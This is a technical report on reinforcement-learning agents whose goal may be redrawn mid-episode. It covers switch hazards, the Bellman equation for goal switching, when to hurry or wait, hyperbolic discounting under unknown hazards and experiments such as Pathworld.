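# How an agent should act when its goal may change partway through an episode

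## The decision problem: a goal that can be redrawn before the episode ends

A goal-switching problem is a sequential decision problem in which the goal may change while the agent is still pursuing it. The agent knows its current goal and, at least roughly, how likely that goal is to change and what might replace it. The problem is to determine how this knowledge should affect the agent's behaviour before the goal changes.

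Suppose someone sends a household robot to the kitchen for a cup, and someone else may call it to the bedroom while it is still in the hallway. The robot could rush and take the nearest cup instead of the right one, so that it has a cup before the call comes. This is *hurrying*, which means choosing sooner or faster rewards under the current goal because that goal may not last. The robot could also wait in the middle of the hallway, close to both rooms. This is *hovering*, which means delaying commitment, or taking a detour, to stay in states that would serve the next goal well, whatever it turns out to be. Or it could follow the *switch-blind policy* and walk to the kitchen exactly as it would if its goal never changed. Each of these is the best choice in some version of the problem, and fairly small changes to the set-up determine which.

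Robots already face this problem. Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *CIRRA*, describe household robots whose users make new requests before an earlier one is finished, and build a planner that can interrupt the current task, merge the new request into it or queue the request for later. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, change a simulated robot arm's written instruction partway through a task without resetting the arm's position. They tested 13 configurations of vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Average success was 95.8% on the original tasks and 1.6% when the new instruction named a different object mid-task. In closer tests on a few of these policies, the arm often finished the original task first. Such experiments measure how an agent responds after its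 goal changes, whereas most of the theory concerns how it acts beforehand. The two are connected because the harm done by a change depends on the agent's state when it happens.

### States, rewards and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the *agent* as the decision-maker and the *environment* as everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes a *state* (for the robot, where it stands and what it is carrying), chooses an *action*, receives a numerical *reward*, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a game or a trip through a maze, after which the environment resets.

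In this framework, a goal $g$ is a reward function $r_g(s,a)$, which gives the agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The goal "go to the kitchen", for example, gives a reward of 1 for arriving in the kitchen and 0 for everything else. Research on agents with many goals usually keeps the goal fixed throughout an episode, as in *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), where the agent receives its goal at the start. In the goal-switching problem, the goal may change several times in one episode, and the environment does not reset when it does.

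The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps away has a present weight of 0.729. We can think of $\gamma$ as impatience, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, interpret it as the probability that the task continues for another step. That probability could be confused with the chance of a goal switch, which ends the goal but not the episode. In this report, $\gamma$ therefore accounts only for delay, and the switch has its own symbol.

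The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, first defines it for a given policy, then defines the optimal policy as the one that maximizes it.

### How the goal switches

At each step, the agent acts, receives its reward under the current goal $g$, and lands in the next state, $s'$. Then, with probability $h$, the environment discards $g$ and draws a new goal; otherwise, $g$ stays. The agent sees the resulting goal before it acts again.

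The probability $h$ is the *switch hazard*. The environment draws each new goal from the *goal distribution*, $D$. Other orders of events would also work, but they give slightly different formulas. For instance, if the redraw came between the action and the reward, it could affect even the current step's reward, which cannot happen under the order above.

A redraw can return the goal the agent already had, so the chance that the goal actually changes in any step is $h(1-D(g))$. For two equally likely goals and $h = 0.1$, this is 5%. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which infers goals from paths through a grid, allows for switches because people often change goals on the way. It instead uses a hazard that counts only moves to a *different* goal, with probability $1/(t+1)$ at time $t$, so the hazard falls over time. If the hazard varies with time, the values below need a time index, but the reasoning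 is the same.

*DynaMITE-RL* (Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest published process to this one. At every step, an independent coin flip decides whether a hidden "context", such as a goal's location, is replaced. The new context can depend on the old one, as when a viewer tires of action films and moves on to thrillers. Here the new goal is drawn from $D$ independently of the old one, which greatly simplifies the bookkeeping. Switches are also simpler here than in a real home. Zhang and colleagues' planner can fit a new request in alongside the old one, and it marks some subtasks as uninterruptible. Here a switch ends the old goal at once, and that goal returns only if a later draw selects it again.

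### The value equation

Write $V_g(s)$ for the *current-goal value*: the expected total reward from state $s$ when goal $g$ is active and the agent acts optimally. The total includes whatever the agent goes on to earn under later goals. The average of these values over $D$ is the *next-goal value*,

$$W(s) = \sum_{g'} D(g')\, V_{g'}(s),$$

and it measures how good $s$ is before anyone knows the new goal.

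Suppose the agent is in state $s$ with goal $g$ and takes action $a$. It immediately receives the reward $r_g(s,a)$, which does not depend on the new goal $h$ because any redraw happens afterwards.

The agent then lands in $s'$. With probability $1-h$ the goal is still $g$, and the expected value from there is $V_g(s')$ by definition. With probability $h$ the environment draws a new goal. If that goal is $g'$, the expected value is $V_{g'}(s')$, and averaging over all the goals in $D$ that might be drawn gives $W(s')$. The expected value from $s'$ is therefore $(1-h)V_g(s') + hW(s')$.

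All of this is one step away, so it takes a factor of $\gamma$. The action may have uncertain results, so one averages over the possible next states (the $\mathbb{E}$ below). And an optimal agent takes whichever action gives the largest total:

$$V_g(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_g(s,a) + \gamma\big((1-h)V_g(s') + hW(s')\big)\big].$$

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the immediate reward and the values of the states that can follow. There is one equation for every pair of state and goal, and we have to solve them together because $W$ contains the values for all the goals. If we treat the pair $(s,g)$ as the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again, with the goal as one more thing that the environment may change. This agrees with *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where anything that the agent cannot change at will counts as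 environment.

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) uses the same algebra for an agent that runs one of several sub-policies, or "options", at a time. When the agent reaches a new state, the option ends with some probability $\beta$, so the value of arriving is $(1-\beta)$ times the value of continuing with the option plus $\beta$ times the value of choosing again. Replacing $\beta$ with $h$ gives the goal-switching formula. However, the option-critic agent chooses its next option, whereas an agent in the goal-switching problem can't choose its next goal.

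### Two parts: the current goal and the payment for position

Since $V_g(s')$ obeys the same equation one step later, one can substitute it into itself again and again. The result is

$$V_g(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \big(\gamma(1-h)\big)^t\, r_g(s_t,a_t) \;+\; \sum_{t \ge 0} \big(\gamma(1-h)\big)^t\, \gamma h\, W(s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent follows for as long as $g$ lasts. (The expectation runs over the agent's path as if $g$ lasted for good; the powers of $1-h$ already account for the chance that it does not.)

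The left-hand sum is the discounted reward under the current goal, with $\gamma$ replaced by the *effective discount* $\gamma(1-h)$, the factor by which each step of delay reduces the weight of those rewards after accounting for the hazard. The right-hand sum includes a term $\gamma h W(s')$ for every step that the goal survives to, which credits the agent for being in a good state if the goal switches then.

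The hazard moves weight from the current goal to the average goal. It doesn't discount the future any further, because the weights $\gamma(1-h)$ and $\gamma h$ add up to $\gamma$. At $h = 0$ the average goal has no weight, and the optimal policy is the switch-blind one. At $h = 1$ the environment redraws the goal after every step, so the current goal matters for only one reward.

Suppose the hallway is five tiles long, and its end tiles are the kitchen and the bedroom. The robot moves one tile per step. When it enters its current goal room, it gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Each redraw is equally likely to pick either room. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $h = 0.1$, the effective discount is 0.81.

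| Robot's tile, with the kitchen as its goal | Current-goal part | Payments | Total value | Value with no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle of the hallway | 0.810 | 0.081 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Next to the bedroom | 0.656 | 0.146 | 0.802 | 0.810 |

From the middle tile, the robot steps towards the kitchen and receives no reward yet. If no redraw comes, it receives 1 on the next step, which contributes $0.81 \times 1$ to the tile's value. If a redraw comes, the robot is next to the kitchen with an even chance of either goal, so $W$ there is the average of 1 and 0.802, or 0.901, which contributes $0.09 \times 0.901 = 0.081$. The tile's value is therefore 0.891, about 1% below what it would be if no redraw could happen. Ignoring all reward after a redraw would give only 0.81. The best move on each of these tiles is to walk straight towards the current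 goal, with or without the hazard, so in this hallway the hazard changes only the values.

### Relatives of the next-goal value

A special case of $W$ appears in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, where Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) average the optimal value of a state over a distribution of reward functions and rescale the average into a measure of the agent's power. The average is $W$ at zero hazard, where the goal is drawn once and never changes. In one of their examples, the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The extra 1/6 comes from choosing after the draw. $W$ also includes the gain from choosing after the draw, because each $V_{g'}(s)$ inside it already includes the best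 response to $g'$.

*Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) treats a version of the problem in terms of cost. In its example, a robot has to clear the dining table. Putting the plate on the desk has the lowest immediate cost, but it occupies the desk and leaves the plate further from being washed, so the kitchen sink may be better overall. The planner adds the expected cost of one further task, drawn from a distribution, to the cost of the present task. This lowered total costs by 5% in simulated blocks worlds. *Courteous Anticipation* (2026) extends the idea to several robots in a shared space, and reports that total costs in a two-robot home were 10.4% below those of a planner that ignores later tasks. In Dhakal and colleagues' problem, a new task arrives only when the old one is done. The robot therefore has a reason to leave things tidy for the next task, but because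 it never loses a goal halfway, it has no reason to hurry.

The payment itself, $\gamma h W(s')$, has its closest counterpart in the work of Krakovna and colleagues, who wanted to stop agents from causing needless damage. They imagine that in each step, with probability $1-\gamma$, a new task replaces the current one in the same environment, and they give the agent a bonus of

$$\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s),$$

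where $F$ is the distribution of future tasks and $V_i^*$ the optimal value for task $i$. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of the bonus that came from tasks with the vase. Two things separate this from the equation above. The weight $\beta$ is a setting that the designers chose, as high as it could go while the agent still completed its task, and they look ahead to only one future task, where $W$ runs through all later switches.

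They also found a flaw in the bonus that is relevant to any reward for position. If a person in the room is eating, the food will soon be gone, and with it every future task that involves the food, so the agent gains by taking the food away. To remedy this, they removed the bonus for tasks that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing. The value equation has no such filter, so it gives the policy that earns the most expected reward, whether or not anyone would want the agent to follow it.

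### When the agent cannot see the new goal

Everything so far assumes that the agent learns its new goal as soon as the environment draws it. If it doesn't, the agent has to act on a belief, a probability $b(g)$ for each goal, and the pair of state and belief replaces the pair $(s,g)$. After each possible redraw the belief becomes $(1-h)\,b(g) + h\,D(g)$, and the agent then updates it with any evidence from the rewards. Without such evidence, the belief moves towards $D$. At $h = 0.1$, after seven uninformative steps, the probability that no redraw has happened is below one half.

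The term $hW(s')$ does not apply when the agent cannot see its new goal, because $W$ is calculated as if the agent could choose the best action for each goal. An agent that cannot see its goal must choose one action for all the possible goals. It can never do better than an agent that sees the goal, and it may have to use some steps to find out what its goal now is.

A changing goal differs from a fixed goal that the agent is unsure about. An agent can hope to identify a fixed goal because old evidence about it stays relevant. If the goal changes, that evidence becomes outdated, and even an agent that knows its current goal perfectly doesn't know what the goal will be later. Liang and colleagues show the problem with confusing the two cases in a small grid world where the rewarding cell moves. An agent built for a fixed but unknown goal got stuck after reaching the first rewarding cell.

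### What decides the agent's behaviour

Four features of the problem determine whether hurrying, hovering or the switch-blind policy is best. The first is the size and timing of the hazard $h$, which sets both the effective discount and the size of the payments. The best policy depends on whether the goal is most likely to change near the start of an episode or near the end.

The equation uses $W(s')$, the value of the next goal from the agent's current state, so it assumes that the agent keeps its position when the goal switches. If a switch instead sent the agent back to a starting point, this term would be the same for every $s'$ from which the episode continues, and a good position would add nothing. The formal model of Liang and colleagues resets the agent in this way, drawing a new state from the starting distribution whenever the context changes. Physical robots stay where they are,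 so their position at the switch matters a lot. In *Causeway* (2026), a real robot arm that received a new instruction mid-approach completed the new task in 42.9% of trials, against 14.3% when the instruction came just before the grasp. These results show how much the timing of a switch can matter for a real robot, but they are success rates for one trained policy over a handful of trials per condition and don't estimate $W$, which assumes optimal action.

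The problem also depends on what happens to rewards already earned when the goal switches. The equation assumes the *kept rule*, under which those rewards still count. Under the *forfeited rule*, the switch cancels them. Under the *judged-at-end rule*, only the final state counts, scored by whichever goal is active at the end. The hallway task gives one reward and then ends, so the kept and forfeited rules give the same result there, but they differ in tasks that give rewards along the way.

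Finally, the equation treats $h$ as a constant that no action can alter, so the robot in the hallway cannot make the call from the bedroom any less likely. If it could, for example by moving out of earshot, $h$ would depend on $s$ and $a$, and its actions would affect the chance of a switch as well as where the agent is when the switch happens.

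## How the chance and timing of a switch make the agent hurry

The hazard enters the value equation twice. It lowers the weight of rewards under the current goal, and it adds a payment for the agent's position. To see the hurrying by itself, suppose that every redraw also resets the world, as in the formal model of Liang and colleagues. Whatever the household robot was doing, it is suddenly back at its charging dock with empty hands. The next-goal value $W$ is then the same number after every redraw, and the payments for position add up to

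$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \big(\gamma(1-h)\big)^t\, \gamma h W = \frac{\gamma h W}{1-\gamma(1-h)}.$$

This total doesn't depend on the state or the agent's actions, so the agent can only affect the other part of its value, the sum of $(\gamma(1-h))^t\, r_g(s_t,a_t)$. An agent with a permanent goal and a discount factor of $\gamma(1-h)$ would maximize the same sum, so in a world that resets, the hazard acts only as extra discounting. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $h = 0.1$, for example, the robot should act as if its goal never changes and its discount factor is 0.855.

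The formula assumes that the agent keeps acting under its goal until a redraw. If the agent can finish its goal, the same $W$ must also follow finishing. Otherwise, an agent with a poor goal might gain by delaying until a redraw gave it a better one.

The reset also erases the robot's progress at every redraw, even one that returns the old goal. The relevant probability is therefore $h$, the chance of a redraw, rather than the smaller chance that the goal changes.

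### From a hazard to a discount

The link between hazards and discounting is older than its use in machine learning. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a reward that might not arrive. If the risk has a known, constant rate, someone who cares only about the expected reward should discount it exponentially, by the same factor for every unit of delay.

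Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, carried this over to reinforcement learning. Let $S(t)$ be the survival probability, which here is the chance that no redraw has come by time $t$. The hazard rate is the rate at which the logarithm of survival declines:

$$h(t) = -\frac{d}{dt}\ln S(t).$$

The logarithm makes this a proportional loss. A fall in survival probability from 0.50 to 0.45 over a short interval removes a tenth of what remained, as does a fall from 1 to 0.9. For a constant rate $\lambda$, the solution is $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, so a goal survives each unit of time with probability $e^{-\lambda}$.

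Fedus and colleagues write this as $\gamma = e^{-\lambda}$, because they let the discount factor stand for survival. Here $\gamma$ is reserved for delay, so the same relation is $1-h = e^{-\lambda}$. A hazard of 0.1 per step corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.105. They also show that, for every policy, the value with discounting and no hazard equals the value with the matching hazard and no discounting.

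In their model the hazard kills the agent, whereas an agent whose goal switches carries on and collects $W$. This difference does not change what the agent should do as long as $W$ is the same everywhere.

### A near reward or a far one

Suppose the robot must choose between a reward of 1 in two steps and a reward of 3 in ten steps. There is no other discounting, so $\gamma = 1$. The same $W$ follows whether the robot collects its reward or a redraw comes first.

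Every plan ends in exactly one $W$, which therefore drops out of the comparison. The near reward comes with the second action, so one redraw can precede it, and its expected value is $1-h$. Nine redraws can precede the far reward, which is worth $3(1-h)^9$. The near reward is better when

$$(1-h)^8 < \tfrac{1}{3}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h > 1-3^{-1/8} \approx 0.128.$$

| Hazard per step | Near reward | Far reward | Better choice |
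|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Far |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.89 | Far |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.16 | Far |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.69 | Near |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | Near |

A hazard of 0.1 cuts the far reward's expected value by more than half but doesn't change the robot's choice. The choice changes at a hazard somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, and above that point the robot should hurry.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a general rule that reproduces this threshold. The agent should wait as long as a reward grows faster than the agent discounts it. A reward that grows from 1 to 3 in eight steps has a growth rate of $\ln 3 / 8$, or about 0.137 per step. A hazard of 0.128 per step corresponds to the same continuous rate.

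The rule also determines when an agent should stop if the reward grows gradually. Suppose the robot fills a basket at a steady pace and gets credit only when it hands the basket over. After time $\tau$, the basket's proportional growth rate is $1/\tau$. The robot should hand the basket over when this rate falls to the hazard rate $\lambda$, which happens at $\tau = 1/\lambda$. That is after 20 steps if the hazard rate is 0.05, and after 10 if it is 0.1.

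The choice depends only on the difference between the two rates, so an observer cannot infer the hazard from the choice alone. An agent that takes the near reward may expect a switch, or it may expect the far reward to grow slowly. Tannira and Bettencourt make this point about experiments on human patience. They also note that discount rates predicted from death rates alone would be 10 to 100 times smaller than those measured in people and animals, so the hazard of dying can explain at most a small part of the measured rates.

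The assumption that $W$ is the same after two steps as after ten is strong. If the episode had a fixed length, spending ten steps on one goal would leave less time for later goals. If $\gamma$ were below 1, a later $W$ would be worth less. Either would give the robot another reason to take the near reward, because it could then move on sooner to whatever comes next. This opportunity cost can exist without any hazard.

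### When there is nothing to trade for speed

Now suppose the robot has only one target, the cup in the kitchen, and the quickest route also has the smallest total penalty. The robot should take that route whether or not its goal may change, because the hazard lowers the value of every route and lowers the slower ones more. The switch-blind policy is therefore optimal here even if the hazard is large. Fedus and colleagues state more generally that if a single path is best in both the short and the long term, every way of discounting leads to the same policy.

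The hazard affects whether the agent should hurry only if speed has a drawback. Suppose a robot can walk to a cup in six steps with no penalty, or run there in three with an energy penalty of 0.2 at the start. The cup is worth 1. At hazard $h$, walking has an expected value of $(1-h)^5$ and running has $(1-h)^2 - 0.2$. With no hazard, walking is better, at 1 against 0.8. At $h = 0.1$, running is slightly better, at 0.61 against 0.59. The two are equal at a hazard of about 0.09.

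Above another crossover, at a hazard of about 0.53, the robot should walk again. With a hazard that high, it will probably lose its goal before it arrives even if it runs, and the energy it spends running is gone either way. A higher hazard therefore doesn't always make the agent hurry more. It makes the agent prefer early rewards, but it also makes the agent reluctant to spend energy now for a later reward, as running requires.

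### Rising hazards, falling hazards and known dates

So far the hazard has been the same at every step. Let $h_i$ now be the probability of a redraw after step $i$. The chance that the goal lasts until the tenth action is the product of the nine factors $1-h_1, \dots, 1-h_9$. The factor $1-h_1$ also applies to the near reward and cancels. The near reward is better when

$$(1-h_2)(1-h_3)\cdots(1-h_9) < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

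Only the redraws that could come between the two payoffs affect the choice, and their order within that window makes no difference. Tannira and Bettencourt give an example from biology with the same structure. An organism that matures later has more offspring per year but risks dying before it matures. When their model uses different death rates for young and adult organisms, only the rate for the young counts against waiting, because the wait is over by adulthood.

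How the hazard changes over time matters because it determines how much of the hazard falls inside the window. The table below gives the chance that the goal lasts from the near payoff to the far one when the choice is offered at the start of the episode and when it is offered ten steps later. The far reward is better whenever this chance is above one third.

| Hazard after each step | Offered at the start | Offered ten steps later |
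|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.10 | 0.43, far | 0.43, far |
| Rising: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, ... | 0.63, far | 0.26, near |
| Falling: 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, ... | 0.26, near | 0.63, far |
| One certain redraw after step 6 | 0, near | 1, far |

Under a constant hazard, the goal has the same chance of changing at every step, so the agent's policy can depend on the state and the goal alone, regardless of the time step.

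A rising hazard favours long tasks at the beginning and short ones later. Tannira and Bettencourt give human retirement as an example. They model a wage that grows ever more slowly with age and a death rate that grows exponentially. The best time to stop accumulating is when the wage's growth rate meets the death rate. In their model, this happens between the ages of 62 and 67, close to actual retirement ages in the United States, although they had to set the death rate at age 65 somewhat below the figures in life tables to get this result.

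When the hazard falls over time, as it does for a robot whose users tend to change their minds soon after making a request, the agent should take quick rewards first and leave long tasks for later. Waiting for the hazard to fall gains nothing if the reward is always available, because the goal can also change during the wait. Waiting can make sense if the agent must give up some reward to start a task, because if the goal is redrawn during the wait, the agent has not given up that reward for nothing.

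A known switch date works as a deadline. If the robot knows that the only redraw will come right after step $T$, a task keeps its full value if it can be finished within $T$ steps and, in a world that resets, is worth nothing otherwise. In the near-or-far example, the far reward is worth 3 if the redraw comes after step 10 and 0 if it comes after step 9.

The average time until a switch is therefore a poor guide to which reward the robot should pursue. If a redraw is certain after step 9, the robot should take the near reward. A constant hazard of 1/9 also brings the first redraw after nine steps on average, but the far reward is then worth 1.04 and the near one 0.89, so the robot should go for the far one. All of the far reward's value then comes from the fair chance that the goal lasts much longer than average.

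Ko and Huh (2026) point out in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* that when the hazard varies, one fixed policy no longer works for all times, although the step-by-step value equation still holds. If the episode has a known last step, the agent can work backwards from the values there, calculating a separate policy for each step.

### When the agent does not know the hazard

An agent may believe the hazard is constant but not know how large it is. To keep the calculation simple, suppose each new goal comes with its own rate $\lambda$, which the agent cannot see, so that $W$ stays the same after every redraw.

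The case that Sozou made famous starts from an exponential prior, $p(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}$. It has a mean of $k$ and treats low rates as more likely than high ones. The agent's overall chance of keeping its goal until time $t$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over this prior:

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty \tfrac{1}{k}\, e^{-\lambda/k}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1/k}{1/k + t} = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

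This is a hyperbola, which falls more slowly at long delays than an exponential curve does. If the rate is high, a redraw usually comes early, so a goal that has lasted a long time probably has a low rate and will probably last a while longer.

Uncertainty about $\lambda$ can reverse the choice between the near and far rewards even if the average hazard stays the same. If the robot knows that $\lambda = 0.2$, the near reward is worth 0.82 and the far reward 0.50, so it should hurry to the near one. If it knows only that $\lambda$ has an exponential prior with mean 0.2, the near reward is worth $1/1.2$, or 0.83, and the far reward $3/2.8$, or 1.07, so it should go for the far one. The robot should hurry when a known rate is above 0.137, but under the exponential prior it should hurry only when the mean rate is above 1/3.

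The exponential prior belongs to a larger family, the Gamma distributions. A Gamma$(\alpha,\beta)$ belief has a density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda}$ and a mean of $\alpha/\beta$. Seeing no redraw for $t$ steps multiplies the density by $e^{-\lambda t}$, the probability of that observation. The result is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-(\beta+t)\lambda}$, a Gamma$(\alpha,\beta+t)$ belief, so the expected hazard is now

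$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta+t}.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) bases its agents on this formula. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the expected hazard starts at 0.2, then falls to 0.1 after five steps without a switch and to 0.05 after fifteen. The actual hazard stays the same, but the agent becomes more patient because each step without a switch lowers its estimate of the hazard.

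If all goals shared one rate, the agent would also learn from a redraw. The redraw would raise $\alpha$ by 1, so a redraw after five steps would return the estimate in this example to 0.2. $W$ would then depend on what the agent had seen and would no longer cancel exactly.

Schultheis and colleagues computed optimal behaviour in two small simulated tasks with a hyperbolic survival curve. In one task, an agent moved along a line with a small reward close by and a large reward further off. It went to the small reward, stayed there for some time, and left for the large reward once the expected risk had fallen far enough. In the other task, the agent could spend or invest its income, and it spent at first and invested later. With exponential discounting, the preference between actions did not change over time in either task.

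According to their proof about when such problems have a finite value, the hyperbola $1/(1+kt)$, which is the case $\alpha = 1$, can give an infinite expected total. This happens if rewards keep coming at some minimum positive rate, because the curve falls too slowly. Their simulations use $\alpha > 1$. The problem doesn't arise for a single reward, such as the near or the far one.

### Does an unknown hazard make the agent change its mind?

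Many people would rather have \$1 million today than \$1.1 million tomorrow, but would rather have \$1.1 million in 366 days than \$1 million in 365. Fedus and colleagues use this example to motivate hyperbolic discounting, which fits it. With $k = 0.2$ per day, waiting from today until tomorrow multiplies the reward's weight by 0.83, which outweighs the extra 10%, but waiting from day 365 to day 366 multiplies it by 0.997, which is too small a reduction to outweigh the extra 10%.

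It is tempting to conclude that someone with an unknown hazard will plan to wait for the larger sum and then take the smaller one when day 365 arrives. Such a change of mind is a preference reversal, and the conclusion is wrong. Let the rewards have fixed dates $t_1$ and $t_2$. At a time $t$ before either date, an agent that still has its goal should weight them by $S(t_1)/S(t)$ and $S(t_2)/S(t)$, the chances of surviving until each date given survival so far. The ratio of these weights is

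$$\frac{S(t_2)/S(t)}{S(t_1)/S(t)} = \frac{S(t_2)}{S(t_1)},$$

and $t$ has dropped out. As time passes, each reward becomes more likely, by the same factor, and the preference stays where it was. This holds for every survival curve, so neither a falling hazard nor an unknown one can produce a reversal between two fixed dates. On day 365 the person in the example has seen the promise hold for a year, their expected hazard is down to about 0.003 per day, and they wait the extra day as planned. Collins, in *Evolution and irrationality*, makes the same objection to Sozou's account, using an offer of wine.

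Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, go further and argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal towards impatience. They reason that as the dates approach and nothing goes wrong, the expected hazard falls, so the person becomes even more determined to wait. That would be true of someone who always discounted at their current average rate without foreseeing that it would fall. Someone who averages over the possible rates correctly has already allowed for the way survival lowers the expected hazard, so their preference doesn't change.

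The two choices about the million dollars are therefore separate problems, and a person can answer them differently without being inconsistent. The same is true of the simulated agent on the line, which went for the large reward only after the risk had fallen. Schultheis and colleagues call this a preference reversal, but the agent is comparing rewards at new distances and with new information. It also becomes more patient, whereas in the reversals that interest psychologists, people become less patient.

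A reversal between fixed dates can occur only if the agent discounts by delay alone, counting from the present moment and ignoring how much time has already passed. Ko and Huh formalize the distinction with two properties. Let $d(x,z)$ be the weight that an agent at time $x$ gives to a reward at time $z$. Weights are *multiplicative* if $d(x,z) = d(x,y)\,d(y,z)$ for every $y$ between $x$ and $z$, and *time-homogeneous* if they depend only on the delay $z-x$. Under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both properties. Survival ratios are always multiplicative. A hyperbola that restarts at every moment is time-homogeneous but not multiplicative, and without the multiplicative property the agent's later choices can contradict its plans.

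For example, with $k = 0.5$, a reward of 1 at time 5 and a reward of 3 at time 13 are worth 0.29 and 0.40 at time 0, so any agent with this curve prefers to wait for the later one. At time 4, an agent that restarts the curve values them at 0.67 and 0.55 and takes the earlier one. An agent that uses survival ratios values them at 0.86 and 1.20 and keeps waiting. Restarting the curve amounts to discarding four steps of evidence that the goal is fairly stable. That could be sensible if the environment had just replaced the hazard with a new, unknown one, but not merely because time has passed.

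Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation for reversals, one that doesn't require forgetting. Their agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later. The ordinary hazard is that crows may eat the fruit at any time. Either crop may also ripen early, with the same small probability at each moment.

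The blackberries are attractive at first partly because they might ripen early. Each hour that passes without ripe fruit removes some of that chance. The raspberries also lose some of their chance of ripening early, but the loss is larger for the blackberries because they are worth more. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the bird is ever indifferent between the bushes, it prefers the blackberries before that moment and the raspberries afterwards.

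Suppose the raspberries are worth 1 and due at hour 5, and the blackberries are worth 1.4 and due at hour 10. The crows come at a rate of 0.15 per hour, and the probability density of early ripening is 0.08 per hour for each crop. At hour 0, the expected value of the blackberries is 0.64 and that of the raspberries is 0.56. Just after hour 3, the raspberries become the better choice. Just before hour 5, their expected value is almost 1, compared with 0.88 for the blackberries. Without early ripening, the bird would prefer the raspberries throughout.

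The bird in this model makes no mistake by switching bushes, since it knew from the start that it might switch and would not want to prevent itself from doing so. To explain self-control, Dasgupta and Maskin add that evolution has adapted animals' urges to typical uncertainty, and that these urges lead to poor choices when the delays are in fact fixed. They cite laboratory experiments in which pigeons first chose a larger, later reward and then often switched to the smaller one. With experience, many of these birds learned to peck a key that removed the option of switching. The theory's preference reversal would not follow if only the near reward could come early during some interval, because the near reward would then become less attractive if the interval passed without it arriving.

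An agent with a changing goal can have the same kind of uncertainty about its own task. A robot waiting for a lift doesn't know when the lift will come, and each minute of waiting may give it a good reason to take the stairs instead. It would have the same reason if its goal were permanent, though an observer might attribute the change of plan to the hazard of a goal switch.

### Pathworld: choosing a path under an unknown hazard

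Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses once among several paths. Path $i$ is $i^2$ steps long and ends in a reward of $i$, so longer paths give more reward in total but less per step. The agent trained without any hazard and learned values with hyperbolic discounting. In the test, the environment drew a hidden hazard rate $\lambda$ at the start of each episode from an exponential distribution with $k = 0.05$, and the agent could die at any step before reaching the end.

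The agent approximated the hyperbola by learning a separate value for each of many exponential discount factors and taking a weighted average of those values. This works because the hyperbola is an average of exponential curves, as in Sozou's integral.

The researchers compared each agent's estimated value for each path with the true expected reward under the hazard. The mean squared error was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent, and between 0.566 and 2.809 for agents with a single exponential discount factor. One exponential agent, with a factor of 0.975, still picked the best path but misjudged the value of others. From the formulas for length and reward, a ninth path would have a true value of 1.78, and this agent would estimate it at 1.16. The second path has a true value of 1.67, and the agent would estimate it at 1.81. Given only these two, it would take the shorter second path even though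 the ninth is better, because a single exponential curve cannot be accurate for both short and long delays.

The advantage shrank when the hyperbolic agent had the wrong prior. Its error was 0.493 with $k$ at twice the true value, 0.814 at half, and 1.281 at four times. Fedus and colleagues conclude that a hyperbolic agent with a poor prior is still generally more accurate than an exponential one, but the best exponential agent had an error of 0.566, lower than two of these three. When the true rates came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.975.

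The Pathworld results support the arithmetic of unknown hazards, at least for one decision at the start of an episode. After that decision the agent has nothing left to decide, so it never uses what it learns from surviving. In a longer task, the method of Fedus and colleagues would restart the same curve at every state, which is the delay-only discounting that produces reversals. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) criticize the method for this in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. They point out that under a hyperbola with $k = 1$, one step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2 at the start and by 10/11 nine steps later, so the best policy has to change with time. Their version, which keeps track of the time, earned higher returns than the original in a simple environment and in Atari games.

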